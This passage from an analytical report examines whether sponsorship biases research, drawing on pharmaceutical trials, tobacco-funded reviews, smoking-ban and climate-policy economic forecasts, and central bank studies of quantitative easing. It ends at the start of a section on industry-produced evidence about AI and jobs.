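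Excluding companies' research would discard some evidence that is unfavorable to them. The documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021 included the company's own research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Ignoring that research because of who produced it would have protected the company. Similarly, an analyst who rejects everything from OpenAI's economics team would reject any finding against OpenAI's interest.

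An exclusion rule also has to define who counts as an interested party. If it covers only AI companies, the remaining evidence will come disproportionately from unions, rights holders and campaign groups, and will tend to favour their positions. If it covers everyone with a stake, including ministers who have promised growth from AI, very few people could do the research.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want to take away companies' control over research without putting an "absolute firewall" between industry and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps them put their findings to use in real products. Under their proposal, journals would require approval from an independent ethics board for all research on people, including companies' own experiments, and perhaps registration. Researchers would analyse private data in secure facilities, and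 independent boards would decide who gets in. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a first step, since it obliges platforms to give researchers access to data. Such access would also address a company's right to review a study, which Barrios and colleagues found especially damaging to readers' trust.

A ban on industry funding would not stop companies from publicising other people's research when it suits them. Weatherall and colleagues simulated policy makers who learned from both scientists and a propagandist. Nobody in the simulation funded or faked research, but the propagandist passed on only the genuine results that favoured the worse of two options. The scientists settled on the right answer, while in many runs the policy makers became almost certain of the wrong one. The simulated policy makers took every result at face value, which real ones may not do.

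The propagandist did best when the research consisted of many small studies, because small studies more often give the wrong answer by chance. With enough money to collect 100 observations in each round, policy makers were harder to deceive when two scientists collected 50 each than when ten collected 10 each. A government that wants reliable evidence on AI and jobs might therefore do better to pay for a few large trials than for dozens of pilots, because an AI firm or a union would then have fewer results to pick from.

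## Does funding shift results that pass quality checks? Drug trials and tobacco

If quality checks catch whatever bias a funder introduces, a reader can ignore the funder. The four views first differ on whether the checks do catch it. Researchers can test this best in medicine, because companies, universities and governments often study the same drugs and reviewers have a standard list of flaws to check for.

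Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% range | Papers |
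|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and independent studies in how well they randomised patients, hid the next assignment from the doctors enrolling them, followed patients up or reported all their outcomes. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the standard checks cannot explain the industry's bias.

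The ratio of 1.27 may overstate that bias, because the two groups of studies did not test the same drugs. Companies pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising, so some of their additional favorable results probably reflect better drugs. One of the review's five authors, Lisa Bero, had also argued publicly for adding funding source to Cochrane's checklist, so the conclusion supported a position she already held.

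The 0.83 measures spin by comparing how often conclusions match results in sponsored and independent studies. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. The figure comes from only six papers, but a reader can act on it by reading the results and skipping the conclusions.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

Cochrane's standard checks cover whether a trial compared its chosen treatments fairly, but not whether the choice of treatments was fair. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, each comparing two of the newer antipsychotics, the drugs used for schizophrenia. They replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and removed the doses. Two physicians then judged which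 drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's. If both drugs had an equal chance of being favoured, the sponsor's drug would win in 27 or more of the 30 about four times in a million.

Companies choosing better drugs to test cannot explain this, because trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone reached opposite conclusions about which was better, depending on who had paid.

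When Heres and colleagues read the full reports, they found several ways in which a properly randomised trial could have tilted towards its sponsor:

- **Dose.** Risperidone's own manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 mg a day. Competitors consistently used more, in some trials up to 12 mg, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 mg caused more movement problems and worked no better. Trials by olanzapine's competitors often capped it at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.
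- **Speed.** Some drugs need a gradual increase in dose and others do not. In a short trial, a drug that starts slowly has less time to work.
- **Patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for years before its newer rivals. Reports seldom said whether a trial had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help.
- **The definition of a tie.** Some trials set out to show only that a new drug was not much worse than an old one. In one, the threshold was just over 60% of the older drug's effect. If the older drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the new one could pass with little more than 12.

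Some of the bias came after the trial, when authors described favourable results at length and mentioned unfavourable ones in one sentence at the end. Other authors presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, making one trial look like several.

Heres and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that any of these choices changed a result. They considered most of the flaws subtle and did not think that companies had set out to mislead. They also counted wins in abstracts, the part of a paper most open to spin. To prevent unfair doses, they suggested letting the rival manufacturer propose the dose of its own drug before the trial starts, so that its self-interest would help make the comparison fair.

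### Trials that never reach a journal

One of Sterne's worries was the trials that companies never publish, and researchers can sometimes count them. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the FDA's files show what the journals left out. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two for 12 antidepressants. (This is not the Turner whose team devised the method for adjusting biased estimates.)

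The files held 74 trials with 12,564 patients. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) reports that the FDA had judged 38 of them positive and that companies had published all but one of these. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* reports that 23 trials had no published results, so 22 of the 36 trials that the FDA had not judged positive were unpublished. Most of the other 14 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, more than nine in ten published trials looked positive, although the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials positive.

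The drugs still worked better than placebo in the full data, but by less. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication had inflated it by 32%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives reductions in estimated benefit ranging from 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 41% for nefazodone. Applying the average correction to every antidepressant would therefore understate Prozac's benefit and overstate nefazodone's.

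Companies also published more flattering analyses of the same patients. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an article that campaigns for such access, describes published reports that left out patients who had dropped out, sometimes because the drug was not working. Suppose 100 patients start a drug, 40 drop out and 36 of the remaining 60 recover. The published report can give a recovery rate of 60%, while the analysis that regulators require counts all 100 patients and gives 36%.

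Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants with 30 trials. The share of negative trials that companies reported honestly had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. But of the seven trials in the FDA's files on one of the four drugs, vilazodone, still only the two positive ones had appeared in journals. Both could pass every item on Cochrane's checklist, and a reader would not know that the other five trials were negative.

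These comparisons do not measure a sponsor effect, because companies had submitted all the trials in the files, leaving no independent trials to compare them with. They also do not show who kept the results from being published, since journals sometimes reject unwelcome findings, as several did with John Hampton's trial of lorcainide. The problem also varies by type of drug. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* reports the same test on 24 antipsychotic trials. Only four were unpublished, and the average effect in the journals was only slightly higher than in the FDA's files, a difference that chance could explain.

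### The same drugs under different sponsors

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom separated a sponsor's influence from its choice of drugs by comparing trials that tested exactly the same pair of psychiatric drugs, or the same drug and a placebo, under different funding. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funders.

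The calculation has two steps, which the antidepressant paroxetine illustrates:

1. When its maker was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, against 31% on placebo. That is a gap of 16 percentage points.
2. When its maker was not involved, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a gap of 2 points.

The sponsor effect for paroxetine is 14 points, the difference between the two gaps. Subtracting the placebo result matters because sponsored trials may enrol patients who are more likely to improve whatever they take.

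Across 509 published trials, the maker's involvement raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations (95% range about 0.07 to 0.27), about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by 10 percentage points; the average chance was 24%.

Some of Oostrom's other figures are reason for caution about that headline result. Giving large trials more weight cuts the effect from 0.17 to 0.10, so small trials account for a good part of it. The effect was 0.22 for antidepressants but only 0.09 for antipsychotics, where it could have been zero. Yet Heres and colleagues, who studied antipsychotics, found that the sponsor's drug won nine times in ten. The two findings could both be right if many of those wins depended on which measures the abstracts emphasised, since Oostrom used one standard measure of efficacy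 wherever possible.

Oostrom then looked for the cause and found that sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were similar in length, dose, number of patients, and patients' sex and severity of illness. These features explained about 4% of the effect, but the uncertainty range was −38% to 45%. Features that reports do not record, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could have contributed.

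Selective publication explained much more. For a sponsored drug, a result one standard deviation better made publication 15 percentage points more likely. For an unsponsored drug, the increase was 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Oostrom added data from 77 unpublished trials to the sample, but there were probably many more. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials on the US public register from 2006 to 2010, only 23% had results in the sample. The estimate therefore depends on how many missing trials the 77 represent.

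| Assumption about missing trials | Share of the effect explained | Effect left over (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% | 0.14 |
| Each of the 77 stands for four unpublished trials | about 50% | 0.09 |
| Every trial in the sample, published or not, stands for four | about 90% | 0.02 |

Publication bias seems to explain between a fifth and nearly all of the sponsor effect. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to it, but that is true only towards the bottom of the table, where the calculation counts each unpublished trial 19 times. The calculation also applies a reporting rate from 2006–2010 to trials going back decades, and assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77 known ones. Some registered trials may never have finished.

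Changes over time point towards the higher end. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that their sponsors had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsor effect was 0.22 up to then and about 0.07 afterwards. Among preregistered trials it was zero, though these made up only 12% of the sample and their difference from other trials was barely significant on a lenient test. A 2007 US law also required companies to report results, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

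If the higher figures are right, they support Sterne's side of the argument over Cochrane's checklist, at least for single trials, because a published trial is mostly as reliable as it appears. But the pool of published trials is biased, and a reader who ignored funding would have less reason to suspect that bias.

### Reviews of passive smoking

Drug companies have to satisfy regulators, usually with results from a randomised trial. People who write review articles have much more freedom, because they decide which studies to cover and how much weight to give each one. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 and checked whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

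| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Reviews by authors with industry ties reached the industry's preferred conclusion seven times as often as other reviews (29 of 31, against 10 of 75). Barnes and Bero reported the gap as an odds ratio of 88.4, after adjusting for each article's quality, peer review, topic and year. This doesn't mean that authors with ties were 88 times as likely to reach the conclusion. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, here 29 to 2 by 10 to 65, which gives 94 before adjustment. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with ties went the other way. If one more had done so, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been 61.

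Even the lowest of these numbers is very large, and unlike the drug figures, it can't be explained by one side having better products or unpublished data, because the reviews covered much the same research. Affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion, so a reader who relied on the quality scores would have missed the problem.

A reader with stricter standards might have caught the problem. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, meaning based on a search for all the relevant studies and on stated rules applied to them. Readers often could not have discounted for funding, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose it.

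We cannot tell from the figures whether ties to the industry changed authors' minds or whether the industry sought out authors who already agreed with it. In at least one case, the industry seems to have influenced the text. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces how the conclusions about smoke and infant deaths changed in a review the industry paid for. According to the article, defenders of such funding who say that academics keep final approval of what they write overlook the industry's efforts to get favourable messages published and spread.

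Tobacco is an extreme case, and the 88 should not be applied to AI companies or even to drug companies. The tobacco industry spent decades trying to create doubt. At the National Academies workshop, David Michaels of George Washington University quoted a memo from the industry's files containing the line "doubt is our product". The industry also sent doctors a newsletter with the headline "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". Its other tactics included suppressing research and trying to change scientific standards, according to a European Environment Agency chapter that expands on an earlier article by Bero.

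### Is the gap larger without randomisation?

The sponsor effect may grow with researchers' freedom, with randomised trials at the low end and review articles at the high end. Barrios and colleagues reviewed 53 medical articles and found that the odds of a result in the sponsor's favour were 1.26 times as high in sponsored randomised trials as in other randomised trials. In observational studies, where researchers analyse what people did without assigning them a treatment, the odds were 22.4 times as high in sponsored studies as in others. Under the discount model, a reader would discount a sponsored randomised trial by about 14% and a sponsored observational study by 63%.

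This matters for AI because many studies of its effects compare firms or workers who chose to adopt it with those who did not. But the 22.4 figure is weak.

The team's own average is 1.39, which means the observational studies can have had at most 3% or 4% of the total weight, so they must be few or very imprecise.

The search could also have favoured dramatic findings, because prestigious journals may be more likely to publish a study that finds a large industry bias than one that finds none. The team kept only articles from journals ranked at least as high as *The BMJ*, which cut 27,140 publications to 4,394. GPT-4o then reduced these to 224 based on titles and abstracts. The team picked 38 of those by hand, then repeated the search and ended with 53.

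The observational and randomised studies dealt with different products and questions, so randomisation may not explain the whole gap between them. Barrios and colleagues suggest that trials are more objective because researchers must preregister them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the articles they studied go back to 1998 and journals began to require registration only in 2005.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Of the 35 that were experiments, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, all seven unfavourable results would fall in the second group less than 1% of the time. So experiments do not remove the problem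 when the sponsor picks the drink and the question. In surgery, by contrast, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that only five of 11 studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results.

Sponsorship plausibly biases observational studies more than trials, since randomisation takes one large set of choices away from the researcher. The size of the gap is unknown. An analyst has good reason to be more suspicious of a sponsored observational study than of a sponsored trial, but not to use the 63% figure.

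### What would settle the matter

The disagreement is about what remains of the sponsor effect once a reader can see everything. Researchers could measure this directly for a class of drugs:

1. List every trial that began, from public registers, whether or not anyone published it.
2. Obtain the full results of each, including patient-level data, from the companies, universities and regulators that hold them.
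3. Analyse every trial in the same way, using the main outcome that its researchers had named in advance and counting everyone who enrolled.
4. Compare sponsored and independent trials of the same pair of drugs at the same doses, as Oostrom did with the published record.

The first three steps remove the effects of selective publication and flattering analysis, and the fourth removes the effect of the choice of comparison drug and dose. If the remaining gap is close to zero, people who would judge studies only by their methods are right, provided they have the whole set of trials. If a gap of about 0.09 standard deviations remains, readers can learn something from the funder's name that no current check detects, and there is still a case for discounting the results even with full disclosure.

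Nobody can yet do this for most drugs. The FDA's files cover the trials that companies ran to win approval, but most of the trials in Oostrom's sample came later, often for marketing. A 2020 estimate put compliance with the US reporting law below 50%, and regulators had not fined anyone. Only about a quarter of registered trials report results, so readers can often learn from a register only that a trial existed. They can still count what is missing, a number Oostrom had to guess.

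Trial registers would not have helped with the passive smoking reviews, because the bias lay in how reviewers interpreted publicly available studies. The equivalent safeguard for reviews would be a rule, written before the search, for which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Two teams with opposed interests could then apply the same rule, and any difference between their answers would show how much discretion it had left them.

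## Are commissioned economic studies biased? Smoking bans, climate policy and central banks

A drug trial measures what happened to its patients, but an economic forecaster usually has to assume much of what will happen, such as how customers will react to a new law. This gives a sponsor more ways to get a favourable answer. That may be why, in the articles that Barrios and colleagues reviewed, studies of whether drugs are worth their price favoured sponsors more than the average medical study did.

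Laws against smoking in restaurants and bars are a good test of commissioned forecasts, because tobacco companies and health bodies both paid for studies, and tax records later showed what the businesses earned.

### Smoke-free laws and restaurant takings

Scollo, Lal and colleagues (2003), in *Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects*, collected 97 studies of how smoke-free laws affect restaurants, bars and similar businesses. 94% of the studies with tobacco industry support concluded that the laws hurt business, compared with none of the studies without it.

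The same researchers wrote that the tobacco industry had supported every study that found harm, which is a slight overstatement. Fuller counts from their review appear in *Smoke-Free Policies* (2004), a report for Ireland's Office of Tobacco Control, which supports the government's aim of a tobacco-free society. Nobody knew who had funded six of the 97 studies. The totals add up only if all six found harm and the researchers grouped them with the industry-supported studies.

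| Funding | Studies | Found harm to business |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry | 31 | 29 |
| Unknown | 6 | 6 |
| Other | 60 | 0 |

Even if all six were independent, only 6 of 66 independent studies (9%) would have found harm. The risk ratio would then be about 10, compared with 1.27 for the efficacy results of sponsored drug studies.

Unlike the bias in drug trials, much of this bias was visible in the methods. Studies that found harm had 4.0 times the odds of relying on subjective measures, such as owners' predictions (95% range 1.4 to 9.6). They also had 20 times the odds of not being peer reviewed (2.6 to 167). Only one of the 35 studies that found harm was peer reviewed, compared with 23 of the other 62.

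The reviewers considered a study well designed if it used objective data such as tax receipts, covered several years before and after the law, tested for underlying trends and controlled for the state of the economy. Of the 21 studies that met all four criteria, none found harm and four found a benefit. None of the industry's 31 studies met all four, so a reader could have rejected them all on their methods without considering who funded them.

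New York City's 1995 smoking law shows why owners' opinions can mislead. IARC's *Impact of smoke-free policies on businesses, the hospitality sector*, a handbook chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, describes a survey in which 35% of the restaurants covered by the law reported a fall in business. So did 34% of small restaurants and 36% of those that earned much of their income from alcohol, though the law exempted both groups.

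Surveys of current customers also miss people who stay away because of the smoke. After Norway banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 2004, 42% of daily smokers said they went out less and 18% of non-smokers said they went out more. Non-smokers are the larger group, so across all adults 12% went out more and 12% went out less.

Some employers and unions, as well as tobacco companies, wanted such forecasts. In 1996 the consultancy CCG used what people said they would do to predict that a smoking ban in Toronto would cut the hospitality industry's revenue by 10.5%. Two employers' associations and a hotel and restaurant workers' union had commissioned the study. The employers and the union both feared losing customers, so their agreement added little to the evidence.

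### The reviewers' own interests

Scollo and Lal worked at a tobacco control centre in Melbourne. The other two reviewers, Hyland and Glantz, had written many of the studies under review. Scollo and Lal's 2004 update, *Summary of Studies Assessing the Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Policies*, lists 26 studies that used tax data, accounted for economic conditions and found no harm. Hyland or Glantz wrote or co-wrote at least nine of them.

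Two researchers classified each study separately, as did a third who knew neither the purpose of the review nor who had funded the studies. All three agreed on 96 of the 97 studies. But a blind assessor can't correct for a biased choice of criteria, and these four criteria came from a 1992 guide for policy makers on smoking in restaurants.

The economists Durkan and McDowell, who reviewed this evidence for the Irish agency, worried that researchers with ties to tobacco control might overstate favourable results. They pointed out that funders of anti-smoking research could also hold back unwelcome ones. To judge studies on their merits, they examined several in detail.

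One was a peer-reviewed study of 235 cities and towns in Massachusetts, 32 of which had adopted smoke-free restaurant policies. It found no effect on restaurants' taxable sales. Durkan and McDowell objected that sales measure spending, so a restaurant that cut its prices to keep its customers could report steady sales and falling profits. They also criticized the study for covering restaurant meals, when the main worry in Ireland was about pubs, and doubted that the journal's reviewers had included economists with the right training.

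Durkan and McDowell still accepted a weaker form of the main conclusion. They found little statistical evidence that a ban would significantly reduce sales in the long run, but noted that more than one study had found a temporary fall. The Office of Tobacco Control, whose side had the better evidence, spun this in its introduction, reporting that the economists had found "no evidence of any adverse effect on business".

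Later research mostly supported the view that smoking bans do not harm businesses. By January 2008 Scollo and Lal had found 165 studies, according to IARC. Of the 49 soundest, 47 found no harm. Of the 37 that used official data but met only some of the criteria for soundness, 19 found harm. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the economic impact of smoking bans* (Cornelsen, McGowan and colleagues, 2014) pooled 39 studies and found no overall change in sales or employment, though effects differed between types of business.

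Gambling was the exception, and dismissing all findings of harm as tobacco propaganda would have been a mistake there. Researchers without industry funding found real losses, which the tobacco control side was slow to recognize. Delaware's smoking ban covered three racetracks with gambling machines. A first study found no effect on the machines' revenue, and Glantz and a colleague confirmed that result after correcting a data-entry error. Pakko used the same data with a fuller seasonal adjustment and found a fall of nearly 13%. IARC judged Pakko's method better, and a study in Victoria, Australia, found a fall of about 14%.

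### Forecasting the cost of climate policy

Restaurants' tax records eventually showed which forecasts were wrong, but forecasts of what a climate law would cost are harder to check, especially if the law never passes. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces how the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, repeatedly hired economists to make such forecasts. Many of these economists worked at the consultancy Charles River Associates.

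In 1991 David Montgomery of Charles River Associates estimated for the American Petroleum Institute (API) that cutting US carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would take a tax of $200 a ton. He estimated that the tax would lower gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income, by 1.7% by 2020 and 2.4% by 2100.

That year, the US Department of Energy estimated that the same cut would need a tax of $500 a ton, which was higher than the industry's figure. President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed mandatory cuts, so it also had a reason to prefer a high figure. When President Clinton's administration later supported a climate treaty, its estimate of the cost was a tenth of the API's.

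Montgomery's treatment of the benefits was more one-sided. He assumed that avoiding global warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100, and that the damage avoided after that would never exceed 0.5% of GNP. Franta found little evidence for either assumption.

In 1993 the API hired Montgomery again, through another consultancy, to study Clinton's proposed energy tax. He predicted that it would eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998 and ignored its benefits. He acknowledged that monetary policy could offset some of the cost, but he and the API left this out of the figures they gave the public. The proposed tax later failed in the Senate.

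Franta also examined the model behind a 1997 study for the API. Its authors assumed that the economy was already performing as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to reduce growth. They also assumed that people would cut emissions mainly by using less energy, and that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if it turned out cheaper than expected.

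Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, later told Franta that the API probably knew the models would show a cost. If so, the API had no need to interfere with the work, and hiring these economists was a case of industrial selection.

### How leaving out benefits fixes the answer

A small invented model shows why better data would not have helped. Suppose a country cuts its emissions by a share q. The first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more, so the total cost is ½cq². Each extra cut avoids the same amount of damage, so the benefit is bq. The net gain is

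bq − ½cq².

Let c be £100 billion and b be £15 billion a year.

| Cut in emissions | Cost (£bn) | Benefit (£bn) | Net gain (£bn) | Result if benefits are left out (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | −8.0 |

When an analysis counts both costs and benefits, moderate cuts produce a net gain and deep cuts a net loss. If it leaves out the benefits, every cut shows a loss, however carefully the analyst estimates c, and shrinking the estimate only makes the loss smaller. A campaign group that counted only the benefits would make the opposite mistake and recommend the 40% cut, which loses £2 billion.

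Montgomery's 1991 assumptions also guaranteed that the policy would show a net loss. He expected it to cost 2.4% of GNP in 2100 and bring a benefit of at most 0.5%, leaving a loss of at least 1.9%. Estimates of AI's benefits can likewise rest on assumptions that guarantee a net gain. Given what it left out, Public First's total for Google could hardly have been negative.

Counting only costs is reasonable when comparing policies that would reach the same target. Bernstein still thinks the cost analyses were sound, but told Franta that they should not have been used to argue against climate policy altogether. He regrets that he could not tell "the whole story".

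### How the sponsor's name disappeared

Charles River Associates disclosed the API's funding in its 1991 report, but people who quoted the results often omitted the funding, much as British ministers later quoted the £400 billion figure without mentioning Google. In a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*, the API's executive vice president, William O'Keefe, called Charles River Associates "an economics research organization" and did not mention that the API had paid it.

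O'Keefe also changed the results, attributing a larger and much earlier loss to a milder policy. Montgomery had estimated that cutting emissions by a fifth would reduce GNP by 1.7% by 2020. O'Keefe wrote in the letter that keeping emissions at or below their level at the time could reduce it by 2% in the late 1990s.

Politicians left out the same information for years. Senator Chuck Hagel called the firm "a leading economic modeling firm" in 1997, when he introduced a resolution to block a climate treaty. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called it "independent". Senator James Inhofe told Congress in 2013 that, to his knowledge, nobody had challenged the firm.

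Critics with a motive to find flaws in the forecasts had found some. In 1997 Florentin Krause, who directed a sustainable energy project, complained that the models ignored how firms and people would innovate in response to a limit on emissions. A 2005 critique written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that curbing global warming could increase employment. But these criticisms didn't reach everyone who heard the forecasts.

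Franta shows that politicians used the forecasts, but not that Congress would have voted differently without them. The forecasts' accuracy is also hard to judge, because the United States did not adopt most of the policies. Franta discloses an interest in the article, as a consulting expert in lawsuits over climate change. The consultants were not far from the mainstream. Bernstein pointed out that a climate policy programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did similar work, but fossil fuel companies also fund that programme, so it is a poor independent check.

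A company's private research usually deserves more weight than its public statements, because a company has less reason to slant research that it uses for its own planning. Franta writes that Exxon had privately acknowledged by the early 1980s that preventing severe damage would require prompt action. Yet in 1996 Lee Raymond, who chaired both Exxon and the API, called the idea that fossil fuels affect the climate an "unproved theory." Outsiders rarely see a company's private research until a leak or lawsuit reveals it.

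### Central banks and their own bond-buying

Public bodies also commission research on their own policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to lower interest rates and revive their economies. Central banks have also produced much of the research on whether this policy, called quantitative easing, worked.

In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing in the United States, Britain and the euro area. They sorted the studies' authors by employer and recorded each study's main estimate.

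Barrios and colleagues used this research to check their formula. Every central bank study in it reported a significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones. On average, bond purchases worth 1% of GDP raised output by 0.24% at the peak. Estimates were about 0.15 percentage points higher in studies written entirely by central bankers than in those written entirely by academics. Central bankers also used more positive language in their abstracts.

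Fabo and colleagues followed the careers of the central bank authors to find out whether researchers had a reason to please their employers. Reporting an effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with later advancing about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is a useful contrast because its leaders had publicly criticised bond-buying. Studies with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic studies did. The evidence is statistically weak, but it is what one would expect if researchers lean towards their employer's view, whether that view is for or against a policy.

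Managers can also influence the work directly. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at leading central banks and received 24 replies. In 38% of the banks, managers always review papers before release, and in another 21% they often do. In a third of the banks, the board at least sometimes has to approve a paper.

None of this proves that the central bankers were wrong. Economists who believe in government action may choose to work at central banks. Academics are biased too, because journals prefer strong results, but that should raise their estimates, which makes the gap between the two groups harder to explain. However, Fabo and colleagues found no sign that central bankers were more optimistic about their own bank's purchases than about another's, although few studies allowed that comparison.

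### Do a few large estimates explain the gap?

Weale and Wieladek (2023) argued in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that a few very large estimates, all from central banks, had distorted the comparison. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which gives extreme values a lot of influence. Suppose, for example, that three academic studies estimate effects of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and three central bank studies estimate 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. The gap between the averages is 0.25, but the gap between the medians (the middle values) is only 0.05.

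Weale and Wieladek used methods that give outliers less weight and estimated gaps less than half as large, which were no longer statistically significant. The difference in language remained. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and Weale had sat on the committee that sets its monetary policy. The 54 studies include one they wrote together and two others with Wieladek as an author.

In a reply, Fabo and colleagues compared the two groups across the whole range of estimates. Central bank studies reported larger effects throughout, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The gap in the peak effect on output was 0.77 percentage points near the bottom of the range and 1.87 near the top.

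They also defended keeping the outliers at full weight, arguing that someone studying earthquakes would not play down the largest ones. Most of the outliers came from papers in respectable journals, and prominent central bankers had cited several of them in speeches.

That is a good reason to include the outliers when asking what policy makers have heard. It is a weaker reason when asking whether a typical central bank study is biased, because an influential estimate can still be wrong. With only 54 studies, a real but modest gap could easily fail a significance test, so the critics have not shown that the gap is zero. Central bankers most likely do report somewhat larger effects, but these data cannot establish how much larger.

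The authors' interests give the original result some support. Fabo and Jančoková have worked for central banks, and Ľuboš Pástor, another of the four authors, sits on the board of Slovakia's central bank, so the finding went more against their interests than in favor of them.

### Who funds estimates of government spending

Governments also have a stake in estimates of the fiscal multiplier, which is how much national output rises for each extra £1 of public spending. An extra £10 billion of spending adds £15 billion to output if the multiplier is 1.5, but £5 billion if it is 0.5. A large multiplier is an argument for spending more and a small one for cutting back, so a finance ministry that has already chosen its policy has a reason to prefer research that supports it.

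Asatryan, Havlik and colleagues (2020), in *Biases in Fiscal Multiplier Estimates*, combined estimates from more than a hundred studies with information about the economists who wrote them, some of it from a survey of those economists. The size of the estimates varied with researchers' national background and policy views. They found only weak support for the idea that funders' interests mattered.

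In a 2019 draft, they had written that their evidence was consistent with funders' interests affecting the estimates. The change suggests that the funding result was fragile, so citing only the draft would overstate it. In this field, an analyst who discounts studies for their funding but not for their authors' views corrects for the weaker influence.

Both versions agree on what reduced the bias. The differences largely disappeared when economists from different countries wrote a study together.

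## AI and jobs: what firms, consultancies and campaigners report

Researchers study AI's effect on jobs with records of how customers use AI products, scores for how much of each occupation AI could do, and payroll or government employment records. AI companies own the usage records, and many outside studies use those records. A company's choices can therefore affect a study it neither paid for nor wrote.

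### AI companies on their own customers

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Most said AI had made them faster (86%), widened the scope of their work (82%) and improved its quality (69%). One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%.

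Anthropic states that the respondents do not represent the general population. About 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% are women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. Someone who tried Claude in April and gave up on it would not be in the sample, so the survey probably misses the people who gained least from it.

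Anthropic found that people who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, a result that favors its business of selling automation. It acknowledges that enthusiastic users may delegate more. The link held after allowing for how long each person had used Claude, which Anthropic treats as a sign of enthusiasm. This is a weak test because a new user who joined out of excitement would count as unenthusiastic.

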